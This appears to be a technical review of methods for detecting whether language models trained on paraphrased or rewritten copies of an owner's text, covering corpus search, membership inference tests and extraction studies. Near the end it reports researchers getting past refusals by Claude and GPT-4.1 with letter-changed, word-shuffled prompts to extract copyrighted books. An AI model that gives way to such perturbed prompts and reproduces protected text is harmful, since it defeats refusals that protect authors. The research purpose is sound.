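Exact search already works at the scale of a pretraining corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a method that cuts a test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and looks up each piece in the corpus. It labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occur there and "suspicious" if 20% to 80% do. Like winnowing, this method recognises lightly edited text but fails when a rewriter changes a word in every 50 characters.

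*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends such lookups to similar words. To search for "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics", drops those that don't occur in the corpus, and pairs the rest with words similar to "gold". It drops the pairs that don't occur, then does the same with "medal". Most combinations never occur, so the list stays short enough to search.

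If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, the similarity of two phrases of equal length is:

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

Identical words add nothing to the sum, and the least similar pair of words affects the score most. For example, suppose a rewriter replaces words in a ten-word phrase with synonyms that have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the originals. One replacement gives a similarity of 0.70, two give 0.63 and three give 0.59. Yoneda and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.6 in their search for leaked questions, so the program would find the phrase after two such replacements but not after three. It compares text word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

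Researchers searched FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 of them, and a search for similar words added 36. They read all 36 and confirmed 29. Of these, 18 had small changes, such as an added comma, and 11 had different numbers. The method finds only light rewrites, so the small increase doesn't show that rewritten questions are rare.

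The program answered 95% of queries within 0.28 seconds. Its index takes up 21.6 terabytes for 6.7 terabytes of text and took about 54 hours to build on a single large server. At the same ratio, an index of the 22 trillion tokens used to train most of the K2-Horizon models would take up about 340 terabytes.

An embedding index can find deeper rewrites, but shorter passages require a larger index. With NVIDIA's windows of 512 bytes, each starting 256 bytes after the last, the FineWeb-Edu text would produce about 26 billion windows. At 1,024 two-byte numbers each, their embeddings would fill 54 terabytes, eight times as much as the text. Windows eight times as long would reduce the index to 6.7 terabytes, but a reused paragraph of 500 bytes would then make up only about an eighth of its window, and the embedding would mostly reflect the rest. Compression can also shrink the index, but it makes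 the search somewhat less accurate.

This probably explains why developers use weaker methods on larger data. *IronLLM* (2026) searched the pretraining corpus for shared five-word sequences and used embeddings only on the much smaller fine-tuning data.

An auditor can use the same indexes to trace a model's output by searching the corpus for a sentence from the model's reply, or something close to it. A long match shows that the text was available to the model in training, but a common phrase may occur thousands of times, and the model may have learned it from any of those occurrences.

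### Who has searched which corpora

In the 2026 searches, developers checked their own data, and outside researchers checked collections that anyone can download.

| Search | Data | Method | Could it find rewritten text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | Developer's own training data | Shared runs of 8 words | No |
| *IronLLM* | Developer's own training data | Runs of 5 words, embeddings | In fine-tuning data only |
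| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Word runs, embeddings, judge | Yes, including translations |
| Xin | 16 public mathematics collections | Word runs, embeddings, judge | Yes |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens | Similar words | Light edits only |

All of these searches looked for test questions, not for an owner's work. The searches that could find a thorough rewrite covered comparatively small datasets, while those of the largest corpora relied on word matching. The K2 Team state that their scan would miss paraphrased and translated questions. The highest share of matching documents they found in any part of their data, 0.026%, therefore does not show how much rewritten text the data contains.

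The same limit applies to *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a corpus of 159.6 million documents written by language models. A search for shared words found 17 documents with leaked questions and another 190 matches that proved false on inspection. The developers conclude that leakage is negligible, but this kind of search can miss reworded questions, and a model that writes educational text is more likely to reword a question than to repeat it exactly.

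Outsiders can't repeat such searches for most models. Tools for searching corpora have improved, but *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that they help only with models whose corpora are public. Some researchers search the web instead. *BenchMarker* (2026) assumes that a question available online is probably in at least one model's training data, and reports that web search followed by language-model judges identified such questions more accurately than exact lookup in open corpora. A web search can show an article's owner that rewritten versions are online, but not that a particular developer trained on them.

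If a court or regulator opened a closed corpus to inspection, the terms would largely determine what an expert could find. An expert allowed only to search for phrases would find verbatim copies and perhaps light edits. To find rewritten versions, they would need permission to compute embeddings and run a language model on the data, and enough computing power to do it. They should also ask for the source documents behind any synthetic text, the instructions given to the rewriting model, and the records that link the sources to the synthetic text.

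## Why membership tests fail on models trained on rewritten text

Most owners will never be able to inspect a closed corpus, but those with access to the model's probabilities can run a membership test with their own article. These tests work well when a model was trained on the exact wording many times. They get weaker as a rewriter changes the wording, and they are weak even without rewriting when the model was trained on the text only once.

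### Four ways to score a text

The simplest test uses only the loss, which can also be low for a common text that the model never saw. Most other tests try to correct for this by estimating how predictable the text would be if the model had not seen it, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *SOFT*.

The Zlib test takes its name from a standard compression program. It divides the text's total negative log-likelihood by the text's compressed length:

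Zlib score = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / compressed length

As with plain loss, a lower score suggests that the model was trained on the text. Formulaic text compresses to a small size, so dividing the loss by that size raises the score and makes a low loss weaker evidence of training.

The Min-K% test averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, often the lowest 20%, because almost any model assigns a high probability to easy tokens, such as "the" after "in". A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text, but a text with few unusual words can score high even if the model was never trained on it.

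The ratio test divides the suspect model's loss by the loss of a reference model that did not train on the text:

ratio = loss of suspect model / loss of reference model

A ratio well below that of comparable texts suggests that the tested model was trained on the article. The auditor needs a reference model that was not trained on the article, which may be hard to find if the article has been on the web for years.

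Researchers also run a bag-of-words control, in which a simple classifier tries to separate the training texts from the others by vocabulary alone, without querying the model. If it succeeds, the two groups differ in subject or date, and the other tests may be detecting that difference instead of evidence of training.

### Learning the rewrite of one sentence

Training raises the probability a model gives to each token in the text, given the tokens before it. Training on the deep rewrite of the Marren sentence therefore raises the probability of "crews" after "forty" and of "thaw" after "March". The original sentence contains neither pair, because it has no pair of consecutive words in common with the deep rewrite.

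The table gives invented probabilities for the second half of the original sentence, with each word treated as one token. The last two columns are for a model trained on the original and a model trained on the deep rewrite.

| Word | Before training | After the original | After the deep rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| forty | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| fishing | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.008 |
| boats | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
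| lay | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| locked | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| in | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| ice | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| until | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| March | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

After training on the deep rewrite, "forty" and "March" become slightly more likely because the model now connects them with Marren and 1854. "Fishing" becomes less likely because the model has learned that "crews" follows "forty". The probabilities of the other seven words don't change.

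The next table shows each test's score for these ten words. The words are assumed to compress to 58 bytes, and the reference model is the model before training.

| Test | Before training | After the original | After the deep rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.91 | 0.25 | 2.82 |
| Zlib | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Min-K%, two least likely words | −5.41 | −0.51 | −5.17 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

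All four tests use the same ten probabilities, so none can detect more than the small change that the rewrite produced. The ratio has the best chance of detecting it, because dividing by the reference model's loss cancels much of the text's own difficulty. A ratio of 0.97 would be noticeable if texts the developer never used all had ratios very close to 1. A loss of 2.82 means little by itself, because losses vary between texts by far more than the rewrite changed this one.

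Results from a medical model show how much losses vary between examples. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested a model whose developers had fine-tuned it on questions and answers about patient records. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.) The average loss was 1.96 on training examples and 2.22 on others. This gap is about three times as large as in the Marren example, yet the loss test had an AUC of only 0.54.

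A model can still learn the facts in a rewrite. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a run of training tokens exactly, from factual memorisation, where it gives the same content in different words. Models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. A model trained on the deep rewrite might therefore correctly answer a question about which winter closed Marren's harbour, while its loss on the original article stays almost the same.

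### Lyrics, news reports and emails

Li and colleagues measured this effect on the Llama-2 model they trained on lyrical rewrites of Wikipedia articles. The table compares that model with one trained on the original articles. The auditor queries both models with the originals. ReCall measures how much a text's log-likelihood changes when text from outside the training data comes before it.

| Test | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on lyrics | TPR at 5% FPR, originals | TPR at 5% FPR, lyrics |
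|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.000 | 0.539 | 100% | 4% |
| Zlib | 1.000 | 0.521 | 100% | 8% |
| Min-K% | 1.000 | 0.563 | 100% | 4% |
| ReCall | 0.999 | 0.558 | 100% | 0% |
| Reference model | 0.971 | 0.603 | 85% | 10% |

At a 5% false positive rate, three of the five tests did worse than random flagging. The experiment used only 100 training texts and 100 others. With so few, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of experiments. Only the test with a reference model had an AUC outside that range.

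The perfect starting scores come from heavy memorisation, because Li and colleagues trained the model on the 100 articles 30 times. That is about the easiest setting for an auditor, which makes the collapse in scores striking. But the size of the drop doesn't carry over to ordinary training, where the starting score would be much lower.

Lyrics are also close to the worst case. Li and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles rewritten in 33 ways. The table gives the five tests' average AUC on the original articles for some of these rewrites.

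| Instruction to the rewriting model | Average AUC on the originals |
|---|---|
| Research article | 0.53 |
| Lyrics | 0.54 |
| Sermon | 0.54 |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.64 |
| Interview | 0.71 |
| Step-by-step guide | 0.78 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 0.79 |
| News report | 0.79 |
| Business email | 0.80 |

Rewriting a Wikipedia article as an encyclopedia entry or news report probably keeps much of its wording. Rewriting it as lyrics or a sermon replaces most of the wording, and the research articles had new sections and invented citations. This doesn't explain why the average AUC was only 0.57 for the instruction to add better transitions without adding information, which should have changed very little. With 100 texts per group, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but the gap between 0.53 and 0.79 is too large for that.

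Across the 33 styles, the loss test averaged about 0.63. It did worse on other text, averaging 0.58 for general web pages and 0.54 for Hacker News posts, each over ten styles. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected only 6 to 11% of the training texts in these experiments.

Li and colleagues also used a collection of impolite sentences that people had rewritten politely. The loss test had an AUC of 0.69 on the impolite originals, higher than its average on the machine rewrites, possibly because people change less when they only need to adjust the tone.

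### Paraphrase with and without the facts

Ertan and colleagues used larger datasets and trained less intensively. They fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed, Wikipedia articles, web pages and Hacker News discussions, with three passes over each dataset. They then repeated the training on paraphrases, and again on the harsher variant that also drops the document's structure and its names, numbers and dates. They averaged the results over paraphrases written by three different language models.

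The experiments covered two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small set of extra weights, which needs less memory and usually leads to less memorisation. The table gives the range across the five datasets, first for the average of eight tests and then for the ratio test alone.

| Measure | Original text | Paraphrase | Paraphrase without structure and facts |
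|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, average AUC | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |
| LoRA, average TPR at 1% FPR | 4–6% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Full fine-tuning, average AUC | 0.96–0.97 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Full fine-tuning, average TPR at 1% FPR | 95% | 18–43% | 4–15% |
| Full fine-tuning, ratio test AUC | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 |
| Full fine-tuning, ratio test TPR at 1% FPR | 100% | 75–97% | 18–60% |

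On models trained with LoRA, membership tests performed poorly even without paraphrasing. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of other texts, they caught about one training text in twenty. Paraphrasing reduced that to about one in forty.

Full fine-tuning gave a very different result. Ertan and colleagues summarise the remaining AUC as 0.7 to 0.8, but the ratio test did much better. Using only the original texts, it still identified at least three quarters of the documents whose paraphrases the model had trained on, at a false positive rate of 1%. The ratio test may therefore be useful to an auditor who suspects that a small company has fully fine-tuned a model on paraphrases of their work. Ertan and colleagues object that paraphrase shifts the scores, so a court could not rely on a fixed threshold.

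They also removed the names, numbers and dates from the original texts without paraphrasing the rest. Under full fine-tuning, the average AUC fell only from about 0.96 to between 0.91 and 0.95. The tests therefore mostly detect ordinary wording. Names, numbers and dates make up a small share of the tokens, and most membership tests average over all tokens.

The amount of shared wording doesn't explain the differences between datasets. The prose in the paraphrased Hacker News discussions overlapped least with the originals, but the tests worked as well on these discussions as on the arXiv papers, with an average AUC of 0.86 for both. This may be because the paraphrased discussions kept links and usernames, which a model can memorise exactly.

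To check that models still learned from paraphrased text, Ertan and colleagues asked each one 325 questions about the documents, and three language models graded the answers from 0 to 100. With LoRA, the average score was 50 after training on the originals, 53 after the paraphrases and 49 after the harsher variant. The model scored about 47 before any fine-tuning, so even the originals added only about three points. Ertan and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing doesn't make a model less useful, but their test is too insensitive to measure how much of the documents' content the models absorbed. On the Hacker News texts, the score fell from 42 before training to 39 after training on the harsher variant.

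Zhang and colleagues propose paraphrasing only some of the training texts as a privacy defence, but Ertan and colleagues found that paraphrasing all of them made membership harder to detect.

### How much wording must remain

Models also memorise texts that appear in their training data only in slightly different versions. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this with copyright traps, invented sequences that an owner hides in a text to detect whether a model was trained on it. They made 100 traps of 100 tokens each, inserted each trap ten times into a different book, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books for one pass. They then used the ratio test to check whether the model had memorised the original version of each trap.

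| Copies of the trap in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

If altered copies added nothing, the second and third rows would also be 0.59. Changing 4% of the tokens made little difference. The altered copies still helped the model learn the original when a third of the tokens were replaced, which left unbroken runs averaging only about three tokens. Each copy had its replacements in different places, so a fragment missing from one copy was usually intact in others. The researchers call this a mosaic memory.

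A rewritten article differs from these traps in two ways. First, the traps kept every remaining token in its original position, whereas a paraphrase also changes the order and grammar. The light rewrite of the Marren sentence still shares seven pairs of neighbouring words with the original, including those in "for eleven weeks in 1854" and "forty fishing boats". A model that learned the rewrite would predict those words somewhat more easily.

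Another difference is that the model saw each trap ten times, including once in its exact form, while a laundered article may appear only once, in rewritten form. In this experiment one exact copy raised the AUC only to 0.59, and a single altered copy would presumably do no better. These figures depend on the training settings, especially the learning rate, so they are more useful for comparing the conditions with each other than for predicting results on other models.

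Several light rewrites of one article could reinforce each other in the same way. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) supports this idea. It compares sequences that a model memorised during fine-tuning with others that it learned in a similar way but did not memorise. The memorised sequences usually shared many more eight-token runs with the rest of the training data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median number of shared runs was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. Enron emails were an exception for one model, but the usual pattern returned when the researchers counted 32-token runs.

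Shared meaning seems to help much less than shared wording. *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the longer journal version of the trap study, varied how well the replacement tokens fit the meaning, also tried full paraphrases, and concluded that the effect is "syntactic rather than semantic". Meaning may still matter a little, since models in the earlier version learned the original slightly better when the replacements were plausible in context than when they were random.

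*Hubble* (2025) also found evidence that models learn wording as well as meaning. It added one sentence from each pair of paraphrases to models' training data, then compared the probabilities the models gave to both sentences. The models began to give the inserted sentence a higher probability after as few as four copies, which learning the meaning alone would not explain.

Near-duplicates are common in real training data. In The Pile, a widely used open corpus, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences also had a version that differed in at most four tokens. Developers often delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but that doesn't remove copies with a few changes spread through them.

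These near-duplicates complicate the definition of a training text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a sequence as training data if the corpus contains any sequence of the same length within a set distance of it. A text whose exact wording is absent from the corpus is therefore still not a valid reference text if the corpus contains a slightly edited copy. An auditor without access to the corpus can't rule out such a copy. The definition would cover a lightly edited article but not one turned into lyrics, which would be far outside any such distance.

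A model may even reproduce a passage whose exact wording it never saw. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a model could complete word for word, replaced the training text containing them, and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant share of them. Near-duplicates left in the corpus could explain this, and so could passages that are easy to guess, such as a standard legal notice. If a model continues an article exactly and the passage isn't predictable, an auditor has good evidence that the model saw something very close to it, but can't be sure that it saw the article itself.

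### Weak signals without any rewriting

Membership tests also do badly on ordinary pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues ran nine of them on Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, so the correct answers were known. Most tests did little better than chance. The same tests did much better after full fine-tuning on similar text, even for one pass.

The usual explanation is that developers train a model on most pretraining data only about once. Each pass changes the weights a little, and the model then trains on trillions of other tokens. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that a model needs a non-trivial number of repetitions to memorise a sequence word for word. A famous poem on thousands of web pages can appear often enough, but a typical news article probably doesn't.

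Early studies reported AUCs as high as 0.98 on pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues cite later work that traced these scores to a popular test set in which the texts used in training and those not used came from different periods. A test could tell the two groups apart by clues to their date without detecting any memorisation. Researchers now use the bag-of-words control to catch this problem. In Ertan and colleagues' experiments, the control's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53, so the two groups differed little in this way.

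Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a strong signal either. Nemecek and colleagues tested a medical model fine-tuned on examples in their original wording, and the loss test identified only 1.5% of those examples at a 1% false positive rate. When they queried the model with paraphrases instead, the AUC barely changed, from 0.539 to 0.540, because there was almost no signal to lose.

The loss test therefore had the same AUC, 0.539, on this model as on the Llama-2 model trained on lyrics. Only the medical result is clearly above chance, because it comes from 20,000 examples and the lyrics result comes from 200. But an auditor can't tell from an AUC of 0.54 whether the developer rewrote the text, trained lightly on the original, or never used it.

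## Testing the model with reconstructed rewrites and with its own output

An auditor who has an article but not its rewritten version can try to reconstruct the rewrite and run a membership test on the reconstruction. The auditor can also compare the model's output with the original article. Researchers have tried reconstruction on laundered data, but most work on model output has looked for verbatim copies.

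### The source in the prompt and the source in the weights

The description-length gain that Guo and colleagues use to compare a suspicious document P with a candidate source S is:

ln p(P | S) − ln p(P)

A membership test with a reference model also subtracts one log-likelihood from another. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) gives it as the difference between two models' losses on the same text. For the total log-likelihood of a text x, this becomes:

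ln p_suspect(x) − ln p_reference(x)

Each formula has one term from a prediction that may have drawn on the source and one from a prediction that did not. Guo and colleagues put the source in the prompt, while a developer who trained on it has put it in the model's weights. This parallel is an inference from the formulas, not a published result.

The auditor doesn't know which x to score. Suppose a model trained on the deep rewrite of the Marren sentence gives each word of "forty crews waited for the March thaw" a probability of 0.6. The log-likelihood of the seven words is then −3.6, compared with −21.9 for a model that never trained on them, so the difference is 18.3. But the auditor has only the original sentence, and with the probabilities assumed earlier for its last ten words, the difference is 0.9.

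The parallel is limited because Guo and colleagues run one model twice, changing only the source, whereas a suspect model and a reference model differ in size and in the rest of their training data. A text can score highly just because the suspect model is better at its subject, so the auditor has to rewrite the reference texts in the same way as the article and compare the two groups. The gains on pairs of papers also don't indicate how large a gain to expect here, because a model can copy freely from a source in its prompt, but its weights may hold little information about any one document.

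### Searching for the developer's instruction

Li and colleagues developed a method called synthesis data reversion, which searches for an instruction that turns the owner's texts into something like the rewritten version. An auxiliary language model, which can be any model the auditor has access to, does the rewriting. Trying every possible instruction is out of the question, so the method begins with 23 styles from a linguistic classification of web text, including lyrics, interviews, recipes, sermons and legal terms. Rewriting every text in every style would still be expensive, so the search first uses only opening sentences:

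1. For each style, the auxiliary model writes a rewriting instruction, applies it to a few of the owner's texts and condenses the first sentences of the results into a template. For spoken language, the template is "So, let's talk about [TOPIC]."
2. The auxiliary model rewrites the first sentences of a few more texts to fit each template. The auditor has the suspect model continue each one and records the probability of the likeliest next token at every step. The average is the style's score.
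3. The five styles with the highest scores form a shortlist.
4. The auxiliary model rewrites all the owner's texts and all the reference texts in each of the five styles. The auditor runs an ordinary membership test on the results and keeps the style that best separates the two groups.

If the most likely tokens in a continuation have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.7. A model trained on lyrics should continue the opening of a song more confidently than the opening of a recipe. However, some styles are so formulaic that almost any model would continue them confidently, and the method doesn't use a reference model to correct for this. Keeping five styles instead of one reduces the risk of dropping the right one.

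A style leaves out many details, such as whether the lyrics rhyme or tell a story. To fill these in, the auxiliary model rewrites five of the owner's texts with the current instruction, and the suspect model continues from the first sentence of each rewrite. If the continuation has denser imagery than the rewrite, for example, the auxiliary model might add "use vivid imagery" to the instruction. It merges its suggestions from the five texts into one new instruction, which the auditor keeps only if the membership test separates the two groups better than before. The auditor repeats this process up to ten times.

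To test the method, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite texts using ten instructions outside the 23 styles, such as turning a text into a Facebook post, a product description or a business email. The table gives the loss test's average results, first on the original texts and then on the reconstructions.

| Training text and model | AUC, originals | AUC, reconstructions | TPR at 5% FPR, originals | TPR at 5% FPR, reconstructions |
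|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Pythia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Wikipedia, Llama-2 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1% | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, Falcon | 0.644 | 0.712 | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| General web pages, Pythia | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Hacker News, Pythia | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

On Wikipedia text, the test now flags about 23% of the articles used in training and 5% of the others. That is too weak to justify accusing a developer over one article. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches only 7% of the training texts. On Hacker News posts, it catches 8.7% at a 5% false positive rate, where random flagging would catch 5%.

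The results are stronger evidence about a whole collection than about one text. An AUC of 0.755 on 100 training texts and 100 others is far outside the range expected by chance, so an owner with many articles could get fairly strong evidence that the developer used some of them, without being able to tell which ones.

The auditor doesn't need the model that did the rewriting. When GPT-4o had rewritten the data and the auditor used Anthropic's Claude, the loss test's AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The method also helped when the developer had laundered only half of the owner's texts, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.73. It was less reliable on the impolite sentences that people had rewritten politely, where the loss test's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 but the ReCall test's fell from 0.65 to 0.57. Li and colleagues suggest that polite phrases such as "I think" are already so common in pretraining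 data that the model continues all such sentences equally well.

The search costs little. With GPT-4o as the auxiliary model, three rounds of refinement cost about $7 and took under 2.5 hours, and 15 rounds cost about $39 and took 13.5 hours.

### The instructions it finds

The search usually ends on the wrong style. When the developer's style was one of the 23 on the list, the search found it in only seven cases. It chose a list of frequently asked questions when the correct style was storytelling, a news report, a blog post, a sales description or legal terms, and an interview when the correct style was frequently asked questions.

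Detection still improved for 22 of the 23 styles. For news reports, the average AUC over five tests rose from 0.79 to 0.90 even though the recovered instruction had the wrong style, while for lyrics it rose from 0.54 to only 0.69 with the right style. Li and colleagues say the instruction only needs to be useful for detection, but an auditor could not present it as evidence of what the developer did.

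It isn't clear why a wrong style works so well. One possible reason is that questions and answers restate an article's names and facts in plain sentences, and many kinds of rewrite contain sentences like these. Another is that the search had several chances to find an instruction that happened to separate these particular texts.

### Scoring the search on its own data

The search keeps the instruction that best separates the owner's texts from the reference texts, and Li and colleagues then report the separation on those same texts, which inflates the result. With five styles and ten refinements, the search can try 15 instructions. If the model had never trained on any version of the texts, and the 15 scores were independent, the best AUC on groups of 100 would average about 0.57 by chance. Similar instructions give similar scores, so the true figure is probably lower.

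Luck on this scale can't explain an AUC of 0.755 on Wikipedia text, but it could explain a good part of the 0.627 on Hacker News. An auditor can avoid the problem by searching with half of the texts and running the final test once on the other half.

Li and colleagues also ran a negative control, in which Pythia had trained on neither the owner's texts nor any rewrite of them. They applied the search with four tests to scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. All eight AUCs after the search were between 0.44 and 0.50, so the method did not appear to produce false evidence of training.

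The control is reassuring, but all eight results are below 0.5, which is odd because a search that keeps the best of several instructions should usually end slightly above 0.5 on the texts it used. Perhaps the researchers scored the control on different texts, or chose the instruction by another measure, but they don't explain. Two collections are also too few to show how often the search would flag an innocent developer. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 1% of the time, the researchers would need about 300 controls without a false alarm.

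Li and colleagues also made detection easier by training the model on the texts 30 times. Testing with a reconstructed rewrite presumably can't reveal more than testing with the exact rewrite, and even the exact rewrite would give little signal after ordinary pretraining. The method is therefore best suited to cases where a company has fine-tuned a model on a small collection of laundered texts. It would probably find nothing if a developer had included the same texts once in a pretraining corpus.

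### Estimating probabilities from replies

Synthesis data reversion needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. An auditor can estimate them by giving the model the first words of a text, asking for the next word many times, and counting how often the true word appears. The auditor then adds the true word and repeats the process. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) recommends going word by word because a long continuation drifts away from the original text, so its later words show little about the original.

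Rare words are hard to measure by sampling. If a model gives "forty" a probability of 0.002, the word appears about once in 500 samples, so an auditor who takes 50 probably won't see it. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* addresses this by also giving credit for sampled words close in meaning to the true one. With that rule, a model trained on the word-swap version of the Marren sentence would get some credit for predicting "port" where the original has "harbour". The rule wouldn't help much with the deep rewrite, which has a different sentence structure.

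*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that estimated word probabilities caught an average of 42% of training texts across several commercial models, at a 5% false positive rate. That is higher than the rates Li and colleagues got with full access to probabilities, but they had a different task, finding laundered text. An auditor could presumably use estimated probabilities to search for an instruction, although sampling every word of 200 texts for each candidate instruction would take very many queries.

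### Aligning the model's text with its training data

An auditor can treat the model's reply as a suspicious document and compare it with the article using plagiarism tools, instead of scoring the article. Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because a replica of its training corpus was available. For each text GPT-2 wrote, they used BM25 to fetch the ten most similar training documents, then aligned the text with each one using an improved version of the program that won PAN in 2014.

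When the researchers checked 200 of the unimproved program's results by hand, only about half of its paraphrase labels were correct. It counted near-copies with one changed character as paraphrases, and it matched sentences that gave different numbers or dates. The researchers therefore required at least one pair of sentences to score between 0.5 and 0.998 with a paraphrase classifier, and the names, numbers and dates in that pair to match exactly. The upper score limit excludes copies.

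"Do Language Models Plagiarize?" covers verbatim copies, paraphrases and reuse of ideas, where one text condenses or expands the content of the other. On PAN data, the improved program found 99% of the verbatim cases, 72% of the paraphrases and 41% of the reused ideas. On a second labelled dataset it found 87%, 79% and 30%. Almost everything it reported was correct, so its counts for GPT-2 are minimum estimates, especially for ideas. GPT-2 produced all three kinds of reuse, and larger versions produced more of it.

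This type of alignment doesn't require shared wording, so it could detect that a model had learned from a rewritten version, but it can't show which document the model learned from. In one of the study's examples of paraphrase, a model fine-tuned on COVID-19 papers generated a statement that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of severe illness. Lee and colleagues matched this to a single training document, although many papers from that period make the same point. An auditor with only one article would have the same problem, and couldn't search the corpus for other possible sources.

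### Continuations that repeat the original

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) test whether a model was trained on a text by giving it the beginning of the text, sampling several continuations and comparing each with the real one. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of words in the real continuation that belong to a run of at least L words also found in the sampled text.

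Suppose the prompt is "The harbour at Marren froze for eleven weeks in 1854," and the model continues "and forty fishing boats were trapped in the ice until spring". With L = 3, the runs it shares with the real continuation are "and forty fishing boats" and "in the ice until". They cover eight of the real continuation's 11 words, a coverage of 0.73. The test can still use 0.73 as its score if the other samples have a coverage of 0, because a model rarely reproduces a text it never trained on, so the best sample is the most informative.

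A model trained on the deep rewrite might continue with "and forty crews waited for the March thaw". This shares no run of three words with the original, so the coverage is 0. Lowering L to 1 would count "and", "forty", "the" and "March", but independent accounts of the winter would match some of these words too. The test can detect training on the original or a light edit of it, but not on a deep rewrite.

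On a set of Wikipedia articles, coverage had an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for DE-COP, an earlier test that also uses only text. As in the early studies of pretrained models, part of this score may come from the articles' dates, because the presumed training articles are older than the others. Hallinan and colleagues therefore built a harder set from old and new versions of the same articles. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

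*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of DE-COP in which the auditor shows the model a passage and three paraphrases of it and asks which of the four appears verbatim in the training data. The auditor repeats the question with the choices in all 24 orders and counts how often the model picks the original. A model trained on a rewritten version of the passage is unlikely to favor the original, and it might pick a paraphrase that happens to be close to that version. Rewriting the training data could therefore push the score below chance.

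### Extracting whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed how much verbatim text a commercial model can reproduce. In 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books. They gave each model the first words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If its continuation at least roughly matched the rest of the opening, they repeatedly asked it to go on, without supplying any more of the book.

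Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent variants of the instruction with changed letters and shuffled words until one worked. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

They then aligned the output with the book in a way that resembles the seeding, extension and filtering of PAN programs:

1. The program finds runs of words that are identical in both texts and come in the same order.
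2. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words, provided the gaps have nearly the same length in both texts, and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words.

For example, runs of 30, 45 and 40 words with gaps of six and eight words between them become one passage of 115 matching words. The words in the gaps don't count. The book's near-verbatim recall is the share of its words that match in all such passages.

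| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book extracted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures come from each model's best run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts on other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised, so an ordinary book would probably yield less.

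The measure still detects a match when only isolated words change. If a model replaces every tenth word of a 120-word passage with a synonym, the program joins the nine-word runs and counts 108 matching words. A rewrite that changes the sentence structure leaves runs too short or too unevenly spaced to join. The program also misses passages that appear in a different order from the original.

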